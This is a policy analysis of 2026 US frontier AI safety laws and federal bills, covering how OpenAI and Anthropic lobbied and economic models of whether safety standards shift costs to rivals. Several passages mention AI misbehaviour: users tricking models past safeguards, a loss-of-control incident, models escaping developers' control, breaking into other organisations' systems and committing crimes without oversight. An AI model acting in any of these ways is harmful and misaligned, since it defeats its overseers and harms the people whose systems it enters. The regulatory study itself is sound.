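OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though not necessarily because of the yearly audits the bill required. In 2025 it asked California to accept a federal safety agreement or the European code in place of state rules. Calvin says OpenAI also worked to weaken SB 53. By 3 June 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as laws it supported.

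Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". Large states pass closely matching laws, creating a national standard in practice that Congress can later adopt. He told Politico that the strategy was modeled on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists obtained nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, partly because they stopped people from suing over violations. The New York and Illinois AI laws also give private citizens no new right to sue.

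Lehane said that these states were going to regulate anyway and that the question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. Before OpenAI's endorsement, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, already required an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. It is therefore more accurate to say that OpenAI accepted the audit duty than that it proposed it.

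In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that state laws should all require a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warns that without discipline the country risks "policy creep", in which states keep adding provisions until developers face a patchwork of laws. He also wants states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, with the federal government leading the testing.

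Matching laws save money because a developer that already complies with SB 53 has little to add for a second state with the same rules, and one state's audit duty can produce a report that everyone in the country can read. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) agrees that the three laws amount to a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. But the warning about policy creep also discourages states from going further, for example by restoring New York's bar on risky releases. OpenAI would then have predictable duties and avoid others that could cost it much more, such as liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane says that a patchwork would hurt start-ups especially, but this argument is weak for these laws because their main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

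Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if that document requires equivalent independent audits. A voluntary agreement to let CAISI test a model would not be enough, so Illinois also rejected something close to what OpenAI had asked of California in 2025.

OpenAI's September endorsements in California are weaker evidence of its willingness to bear costs than its May endorsement of the Illinois bill, which came while legislators could still have removed the audits. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company backed four bills, including those on independent assessments and auditors. Nair (2026) dates the endorsement to 9 September, the day Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The legislature had already passed SB 813, with the Senate approving the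 final text by 37 votes to 0. Neither law requires OpenAI to buy anything.

### How others saw the companies' support

Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement, because he had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. He thought the endorsement looked like a "deliberate reset" after a period of haphazard lobbying. His praise is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

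Politico reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but legislators elsewhere may well notice the spending against a colleague who wrote a stricter bill. Politico also describes the laws OpenAI favours as more permissive than safety advocates would like.

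Anthropic's record on audits is mixed. It endorsed SB 53 only after legislators had removed the bill's audit requirement. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and counted the transparency law Anthropic proposed in 2025 among the lightest. But Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that third parties judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough, which goes well beyond checking that a company has kept its promises.

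CSIS was also surprised that Anthropic's 2025 proposal contained no duty to protect model weights. Anthropic already planned to spend heavily on security, so including that duty would have been an obvious way to burden its rivals. The omission is evidence against the charge that Anthropic selects practices because they are expensive for others, but it also made the proposal less useful to the public.

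According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would require independent audits, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional, as California does. If OpenAI asks Massachusetts to require audits, or defends Michigan's requirement when other companies object, it will be less plausible that OpenAI supported the Illinois law only because legislators were about to pass it anyway.

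## Federal proposals drafted or backed by AI companies

A federal law can add to a frontier developer's duties, but it can also cancel duties that states have imposed, which lawyers call pre-emption. OpenAI hopes Congress will adopt the matching state laws it supports. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic set out what they think a federal law should contain.

There are four main proposals:

- The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June.
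- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is their narrower bill on catastrophic risk, introduced on 23 July. OpenAI supports parts of it.
- OpenAI published a blueprint for frontier safety on 3 June and called for compulsory national rules on 9 September.
- Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June and circulated a draft bill in Congress in October.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
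|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million a year; some duties start at $500 million | All frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | A "handful" of well-resourced developers | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Outside checks | Licensed organisations check compliance and judge the safety measures | Yearly compliance audit; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Independent assessments | Regular evaluation of the company and its models |
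| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | No figure | Not public |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No special power | Secretary of Commerce can issue an order | Shared rules on when to slow or stop | Commerce Department can ask a judge |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No figure | Not public |
| State laws | Displaces laws on how developers build models, for three years | Displaces laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | States should act until Congress does | Displaces some laws on the same three subjects |

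### The two House texts

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), closely follows SB 53. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and every covered developer to publish a report with each new model.

The draft went further on audits than Illinois, where an auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. Under the draft, organisations licensed by the federal testing body CAISI would also judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports some industry pushback against these provisions.

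The incidents that developers had to report included failures of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, this could cover every time a user tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards. A company with hundreds of millions of users would then have far more to report than a small rival. The FRONTIER Act leaves this category out.

Key members of both parties harshly criticised the draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate. Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. Most of it went into eleven bills, and the rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

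The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it:

1. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
2. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly auditor and register with the government.
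3. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also pay a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

These thresholds would cover some companies that SB 53 mostly exempts and leave out some that it covers. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $1.5 billion on AI does not have to publish a framework in California, but would have to under the FRONTIER Act. The reverse is true of a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI. The government could later raise the thresholds, but not lower them.

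Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This is probably the bill's most important difference from the state laws, which let a company save money by writing a modest framework. Companies that lag on safety would lose that option, and the leaders' frameworks might not meet the minimum.

The continuing assessments would be new even to the leading companies. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and report at least every six months. The developer would have two weeks to answer any recommendations. The bill would fine a developer for not answering, but not for rejecting the advice, although federal rules could make some corrections compulsory. Anthropic reportedly took in more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants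 a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so it would easily pass the revenue threshold for this tier. Smaller rivals would not have to pay for these assessments.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal possible. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Several leading developers have dropped or weakened their own promises to pause, so such an order could cost them a great deal.

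The emergency section would also benefit developers. It would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer would know who could stop its model, on what evidence and for how long.

The FRONTIER Act would also cover incidents that SB 53 may miss. Loss of control of a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

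### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on the state frontier laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider government plan for AI threats to national security and public safety. In September, Lehane wrote that the country needed compulsory regulation based on what models can do. He asked for common testing, independent assessments, better cybersecurity and clear incident-reporting rules. He also wanted developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates people's intentions, and to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into.

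Neither the blueprint's announcement nor Lehane's post gives a size threshold or an amount for fines, so the cost of these proposals is hard to estimate. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is somewhat more concrete. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Lehane endorsed the bill's audits at a meeting with lawmakers on 15 September, and that OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. But OpenAI supports only parts of the bill and could still oppose others, such as the emergency orders.

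Anthropic's draft bill is private, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

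The table below compares the companies' requests with what they were already doing.

| Company | Duty it proposes | Did it already do this? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common testing | Mostly: it has a federal testing agreement and uses outside testers |
| OpenAI | Independent assessments | In part: outsiders test its models, but it doesn't appear to have bought a full audit |
| OpenAI | Incident reports to government | California has required them since January 2026 |
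| OpenAI | Monitoring for misbehaviour | Yes, after it strengthened its safeguards in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Notice to organisations its models break into | Not as a general policy; it was still developing a framework for reporting incidents |
| Anthropic | Model testing, safety plans and reports | Yes |
| Anthropic | Whistleblower protection | In part, and California now requires it |
| Anthropic | Regular outside evaluation of the company | In part |
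| Anthropic | Halting a model if a judge orders it | No; it dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026 |

The critics' argument about OpenAI's August proposals to California applies equally to its request for compulsory monitoring. OpenAI had already begun monitoring everything its Astra model did in a session, including the model's written reasoning.

Outside evaluation is a less clear case. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices. A federal duty to accept evaluators would therefore cost them less than it would have in the spring. But both promises were too recent to show whether the companies would keep them, and the companies, which were asking for a law at the time, may have made them partly because one might pass.

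Anthropic's size threshold does not look like an attempt to burden small competitors, because it is more generous to some start-ups than the one members of Congress proposed in the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that spends $400 million a year on AI and earns $60 million would count as a large developer under the Act, because its spending adds up to $1.2 billion over three years. Anthropic's June framework would exempt it.

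### How pre-emption changes the count

A federal law can save a company money by ending state duties. The added cost then becomes:

added cost = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *a* − *s*

The new term, *s*, is what the company saves on state paperwork and on state duties that the federal law doesn't repeat. State laws already in force also raise *p*, the chance that the company would follow the practice anyway. For example, California requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, so *p* for that practice is close to 1 even for laggards.

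Suppose, using invented figures, that Congress requires a practice that costs $40 million a year and that no state requires. Without the law, the leader would certainly keep the practice and the laggard would never adopt it. The law also ends $2 million of duplicate state paperwork and a stricter state duty that costs each company $8 million.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the practice because of the law | $0 | $40 million |
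| New federal paperwork and legal exposure | $3 million | $3 million |
| Saving from displaced state duties | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Added cost | −$7 million | $33 million |

The leader is $7 million a year better off. With pre-emption, a safety law can save its proposer money overall, whereas without it the proposer always pays at least for the paperwork. The public loses little when the duplicate paperwork ends, but it may lose something important when the $8 million duty ends, depending on how much that duty protected people.

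A federal law could also require only what every large developer already does and cancel any stricter rules. In the example, both companies would save $7 million. The public would bear the loss and no cost would shift to the laggard, so critics who look only for harm to competitors would miss it.

Companies may also value protection from state laws that don't exist yet. A one-in-five chance of a new duty costing $50 million a year is worth $10 million a year to avoid. The Los Angeles Times reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite an executive order in which President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state laws. *s* would be smaller if courts were likely to strike these laws down anyway, but by June the administration had given no sign that it had sued a state under the order.

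The two House texts would displace different sets of laws. The Great American AI Act would displace state laws on how developers build models for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Saxena reports that it would also displace a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarks. The draft's model reports would not have to describe training data, so developers would save the cost of preparing those summaries without taking on an equivalent federal duty.

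The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. As worded, it would still let a state pass a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047, or a ban on risky releases like the one New York dropped. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive too. The federal duties are at least as strict as the state ones on most points, so developers would save mainly by filing fewer reports.

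The FRONTIER Act would ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk only in reports on models, while SB 53 bans them in general. The bill would give large developers a year after it became law to publish a federal framework but would not delay pre-emption, so they could spend up to a year without an enforceable duty to have one. The pre-emption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations". A court might decide that existing state duties are not new and so still apply, though the summary suggests that the sponsors meant to displace them. The clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

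### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company's October draft bill would override some state laws, including California's. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", and would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation.

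Anthropic's two positions are consistent if its draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but thought it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, Congress could pass the House bill instead and get a stronger federal law while displacing the same kinds of state law.

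One likely reason for his judgement is the difference in how the government could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order that the developer could challenge afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge. The draft also covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft is stronger in at least one respect, because it would protect whistleblowers and the House bill has no section on them.

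Requiring a judge's approval is an obvious safeguard, since an official could misuse the power to shut down a company's product. Anthropic also has a particular interest in the requirement because, CNA reports, the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The draft would forbid any other department, agency or official from suspending a model, so it could save Anthropic from another costly interruption. In the added-cost formula, this would reduce *a*.

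It is hard to tell whether the draft would lower Anthropic's costs overall. Anthropic would have to pay for the Illinois audits even without a federal law, so only part of the cost of outside evaluation would be new. The draft would add evaluations of the models themselves and the risk of a court order, but it would also save Anthropic some state paperwork and protect it from stricter state duties on the same subjects.

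*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it displaces only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In the invented example, the leader would still save $2 million on paperwork but would have to meet the $8 million state duty, so it would lose $1 million a year from the law instead of gaining $7 million.

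### The renewed accusations of regulatory capture

In August 2026, David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar, repeated the charge he had made against Anthropic the previous October. The investor Gavin Baker had just claimed on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this.

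Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends" on what is in it. He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", Kahn reports. Anthropic's proposed thresholds support his claim for start-ups, but Meta and xAI are too large for the exemption, so the thresholds wouldn't resolve a complaint from either company.

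Sacks also warned that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in long queues for approval, like drivers at state licensing offices. That description would better suit a law that required the government to license every model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has met its filing duties can release a model without permission unless the government orders it to stop. By published accounts, the same is true of Anthropic's draft.

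Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the danger to competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. This is a good argument for having some rules, but restaurants are much cheaper to start than frontier AI companies. The cost of computing is a better answer to Sacks, because it already keeps most companies out. An audit is a small expense for a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would require one.

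The dispute resumed in September after Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, with outside evaluators in their offices. He named METR as a suitable evaluator. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel and said METR was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

A column by Erick Erickson in Townhall developed the argument. It repeated the familiar objection that audits weigh most heavily on start-ups, and pointed out that Amodei's essay didn't mention product liability. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it could cost Anthropic far more than audits would. The column named Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because its open models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at his request, so its factual claims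 need checking against other sources.

The point about start-ups is again weak because the proposals exempt most of them. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, by the column's own figure, so it can afford an audit. But the omission of liability deserves attention. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two proposals, one by Trahan and one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A leading developer that supported either would accept a cost that could grow with its sales.

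Whether or not the complaint about METR is fair to METR, the concern behind it is also reasonable, because an evaluator that shares donors or staff with a company might be reluctant to criticise it. The FRONTIER Act would make assessors of the largest developers disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry before getting a licence. If the government applied this test strictly, it might refuse a licence to an organisation with close ties to Anthropic.

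Critics on the left had similar suspicions. Noah (2026) argued in *The New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was wrong to think AI needed no regulation, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI had tried to answer this kind of criticism a week earlier. Lehane wrote that frontier rules should not apply to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier, and that a federal law should avoid "entrenching incumbents". He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open models. These limits are sensible, but without figures they commit OpenAI to little. Under a rule for a "handful" of developers, OpenAI would still compete with many companies without equivalent duties. The practices Congress chose would determine whether OpenAI shifted costs to the other developers covered by the rule.

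### Who should write the standards

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor.

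SB 53 fails the first of these conditions because each company chooses what to promise in its framework. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first condition because a federal official would set minimum requirements. It meets the second by requiring audits but fails the third because it would override even stricter state laws. Trahan's reported rewrite would leave those stricter laws in place. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluation but stop states from setting stricter rules on some subjects.

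If the government wrote the standards, a company would find it harder to get its own practices made mandatory. Officials could require something that no developer does, and the leading developers would then face new compliance costs too. Officials could also choose badly, since developers know much more about how their models work. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to include widely accepted industry practices in their frameworks, so even government standards might resemble what the leaders already do. Dickinson's concern about who supplies the wording would then still apply, to officials' advisers as well as legislators.

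The letter's demand about state laws would cost the leading companies the most if stricter state duties followed. OpenAI's position on this is ambiguous. Lehane wants matching state laws, but he also wrote that this "does not mean freezing requirements in place". If OpenAI supported Trahan's rewrite, it would give up some of the savings pre-emption could bring.

### Congress in early December 2026

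None of the four proposals had become law by early December. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, and that Congress might combine it with the rest of the package for a December vote. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. But Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him.

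The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before then will have to be reintroduced. President Trump can still veto bills, and he has pressed Congress to override state AI laws, so he may oppose a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force.

Democrats can also choose from more demanding proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Representative Ted Lieu plans to seek a mandatory shutdown capability, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write new bills.

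## Tests for telling a cost shift from a raised floor

Any minimum standard costs the companies below it more than the companies already above it. The added-cost formula shows how little this proves. If a leader and a laggard face the same cost *c* for a practice, and the same paperwork and legal exposure, then

laggard's added cost − leader's added cost = (leader's *p* − laggard's *p*) × *c*

In a hypothetical case, the practice costs $40 million a year, and without a law the leader would have a 90% chance of following it and the laggard a 20% chance. The law's expected cost is then $28 million a year higher for the laggard than for the leader. The difference would be the same if the practice achieved nothing, because the formula leaves out the harm that the practice prevents. An even split also proves little, because a pointless duty that no company had considered would cost them all the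 same.

Economists' models of minimum standards also include how companies and regulators react to each other. Three of these models are relevant to AI safety laws, and each gives a different reason for concern.

### A mild standard can hurt the leader

In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) studied an industry in which companies compete on quality and price, and better quality means higher fixed costs. They try to keep their products different, because customers choosing between two similar products buy the cheaper one. A minimum standard forces the low-quality company to move closer to the leader in quality. The leader already meets the standard, but it raises its own quality to restore some of the gap. It can't restore all of it, so price competition intensifies.

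The table shows a simple two-company version, in arbitrary units. It assumes that customers vary evenly in how much they value quality, each buys at most one product, and the cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality. The mild standard is 60 and the strict one is 100.

| | No standard | Mild standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's quality | 48 | 60 | Leaves the market |
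| Leader's quality | 253 | 255 | 250 |
| Share of customers who buy | 79% | 80% | 50% |
| Laggard's profit | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Leader's profit | 244 | 225 | 313 |

The mild standard costs the leader 19 units of profit and the laggard only 1, even though the leader was already far above the minimum. A leader that cared only about profit would oppose it. Under the strict standard, the laggard can no longer cover its costs and leaves the market, and the leader's profit rises by 28%. The critics' theory therefore holds only if a standard is strict enough to push a rival out, or nearly out. The laws passed so far are unlikely to do that to Meta or xAI, and their revenue thresholds exempt most companies that could not afford to comply.

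Ronnen's model assumes that customers notice quality and pay for it. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer guards the model's weights well, so a developer that leads on that practice may have no advantage with customers to lose. A developer that sells to banks or governments partly on its reputation for caution has more to lose. Amazon was in a similar position with its $15 wage, because a federal minimum at that level would have ended its advantage in keeping workers.

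According to Ronnen, a well-chosen standard increases social welfare even counting only the effects on buyers and sellers, and the case for one is stronger when a high-quality product also benefits other people, as safety products do. But the result depends on how companies compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that companies choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. Similarly, Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, found that with three companies, a standard raised average quality but reduced the country's welfare if all three were domestic.

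AI developers post prices, which fits Ronnen's assumption, but they must also commit to computing capacity long before they sell it, which is closer to Valletti's. These models therefore don't establish whether a mild safety law would benefit AI companies and their customers. Even if the law harmed them, it could still be worthwhile if it protected enough other people.

### Committing early to get a weaker standard

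The worry in the second model is nearly the opposite, that a leader's voluntary practice makes the law too lenient. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, also modelled two companies that differ in quality. In their model, a high-quality company that commits to a quality level before the regulator acts can induce the regulator to set a weaker standard. They also noted that companies often win public acclaim for exceeding the legal minimum, especially on environmental matters.

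Ronnen's result helps explain why. A strict standard normally raises the laggard's quality and also pushes the leader to improve. Once the leader has committed to a quality level, the second benefit disappears, so the regulator gains less from being strict and the leader keeps more of its lead.

Some of the history of AI laws fits this model. Leading developers published safety frameworks from 2023, and California's legislature later cited those frameworks as industry best practice in a law that lets each company decide what its framework contains. CSIS found a similar pattern across American states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a 2025 paper, makes the related argument that companies' supposedly protective technologies steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

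The fit is far from perfect, though. California's legislature passed the stricter SB 1047 after the first frameworks appeared, and Newsom vetoed it. The strategy also works only if the regulator believes the company can't reverse its commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and a regulator who expects such reversals has good reason to write a stricter law.

### Weak rules aimed at the wrong company

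Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled AI directly. A developer builds a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its performance and safety. A second company then adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare, and may invest more in both. The two companies share the revenue. Before any of this, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both.

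The figures below follow their basic example but leave out performance. Revenue equals the product's final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The minimums in the second and third rows are invented.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
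| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A rule that requires the adapter to reach 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The developer earns slightly more, and the adapter loses most of its profit. Laufer and colleagues call this outcome backfiring.

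In the model, a rule backfires only when its minimum is at or below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway, and never when it applies to the developer alone. If the two companies can bargain over how to share the revenue, only a narrow range of rules backfire, and they do little damage.

The last row of the table shows why companies might want to be regulated. The developer and the adapter would each earn more if both invested more, but the developer knows that, without a rule, the adapter would do better by cutting its investment at the last moment. A law removes that incentive, and the paper's first version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), suggests that developers might seek regulation for this reason. A company that calls for rules may therefore expect to gain from them without anyone else losing.

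Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as proof of what can happen, not as policy advice. Their model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show how a law would affect competition between, say, Anthropic and Meta. It does reveal an easily missed cost shift, in which a developer asks legislators to regulate only the uses of AI and so sends the cost to its own customers. SB 53, the European code and the Illinois law all put their main safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, which would avoid this cost shift.

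### Six questions about a proposal

The models and the earlier cases suggest six questions to ask when a company backs a safety law:

1. Does the law ask for more than the company already does?
2. Would the company otherwise have dropped the practice?
3. Does the practice reduce a real harm?
4. May rivals reach the same level of safety by another method?
5. Does the company back enforcement, and duties it doesn't yet meet?
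6. Does the law only set a minimum, or does it also block stricter rules?

A law that requires exactly what its proposer already does looks like a cost shift. It looks less like one if it would make the proposer hire people, delay releases or admit inspectors. Counting new duties can mislead, however, because a law might add five cheap filings for the proposer and one expensive practice for everyone else. A company may also adopt a practice because it expects a law to require it, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done with outside evaluators. That company will seem to have nothing to lose from the law, even though it started paying for the practice because of it.

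*p* depends on whether the company would have dropped the practice without the law. A company is likely to keep a practice that is cheap, that customers demand or that another law already requires. It is less likely to keep one that competitors have dropped or that gets more expensive as models improve. But a company's record on one practice is a poor guide to another. For example, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept its commitment to ASL-3 safeguards. The law also has to stop the company from dropping the practice, or the company gives up nothing by supporting the law.

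The value of the practice is the hardest of the six to judge. A law suggests a cost shift if it requires documents that no official or researcher reads, and a raised floor if it requires tests that have already caught dangerous behaviour. Catastrophes are rare, so a lack of past disasters doesn't show that a precaution is useless. The company proposing the law may know the most about the danger but also have a reason to exaggerate it, as Sacks complained about Anthropic. Even a real benefit may not justify the whole burden. Meat inspectors kept diseased carcasses off the market, but the 1906 law could have achieved this without excluding packers the government considered too small for an inspector.

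A law that prescribes the proposer's own procedures looks more like a cost shift than one that allows any equally effective method. But a flexible law requires somebody to decide which methods are equally effective, and sometimes no alternative exists. For example, a law that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model will burden those that publish their weights more than those that don't, however flexible the wording. That extra burden may reflect a real difference in risk, in which case removing it would make the law worse.

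If a company wants a duty for its rivals but opposes the inspectors and fines that would enforce it on everyone, critics have good evidence of a cost shift. In the 1890s, the Chicago packers wanted the government's stamp while some of them secretly sold condemned meat. Support for a costly duty counts in a company's favour if it comes before the outcome is decided, as OpenAI's did for the Illinois audits. Support for strict enforcement can also be self-serving, because a leading company may expect its rivals to pay most of the fines. A company can also oppose a duty simply because the duty is badly designed.

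The last question is whether the law pre-empts other rules, which can save the proposer more than the law costs it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state AI laws. But some of the blocked rules may be duplicates that protect nobody, and a small developer may value a single set of rules even more than a large one does.

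### The questions applied to four texts

The company in question is Anthropic for SB 53 and the draft federal bill, and OpenAI for the Illinois law. No company proposed the European code, so its column covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading developers that signed it.

| | California's SB 53 | European code | Illinois's SB 315 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more than the company did? | A little: reports to the state, and fines for breaking its own framework | Yes: longer outside evaluations and full reports to the regulator | Yes: a yearly independent audit | Yes: court orders to halt a model, and more outside evaluation |
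| Would the company have dropped the practice? | Unlikely for publishing a framework | Likely for refusing unacceptable risks when competitors don't | It doesn't appear to have had such audits | Unlikely for testing; it had already dropped its promise to pause |
| Reduces a real harm? | Somewhat, by informing the public | Probably, if the AI Office is strict | Depends on what each framework promises | Possibly a great deal, if courts act in time |
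| Other methods allowed? | Yes, almost any | Yes, if equally effective | Yes for safety measures, no for the audit | Not public |
| Backs enforcement and new duties? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Leaves room for stricter rules? | Yes; Illinois went further | Yes; its standard rises with the state of the art | Yes | No, on some subjects |

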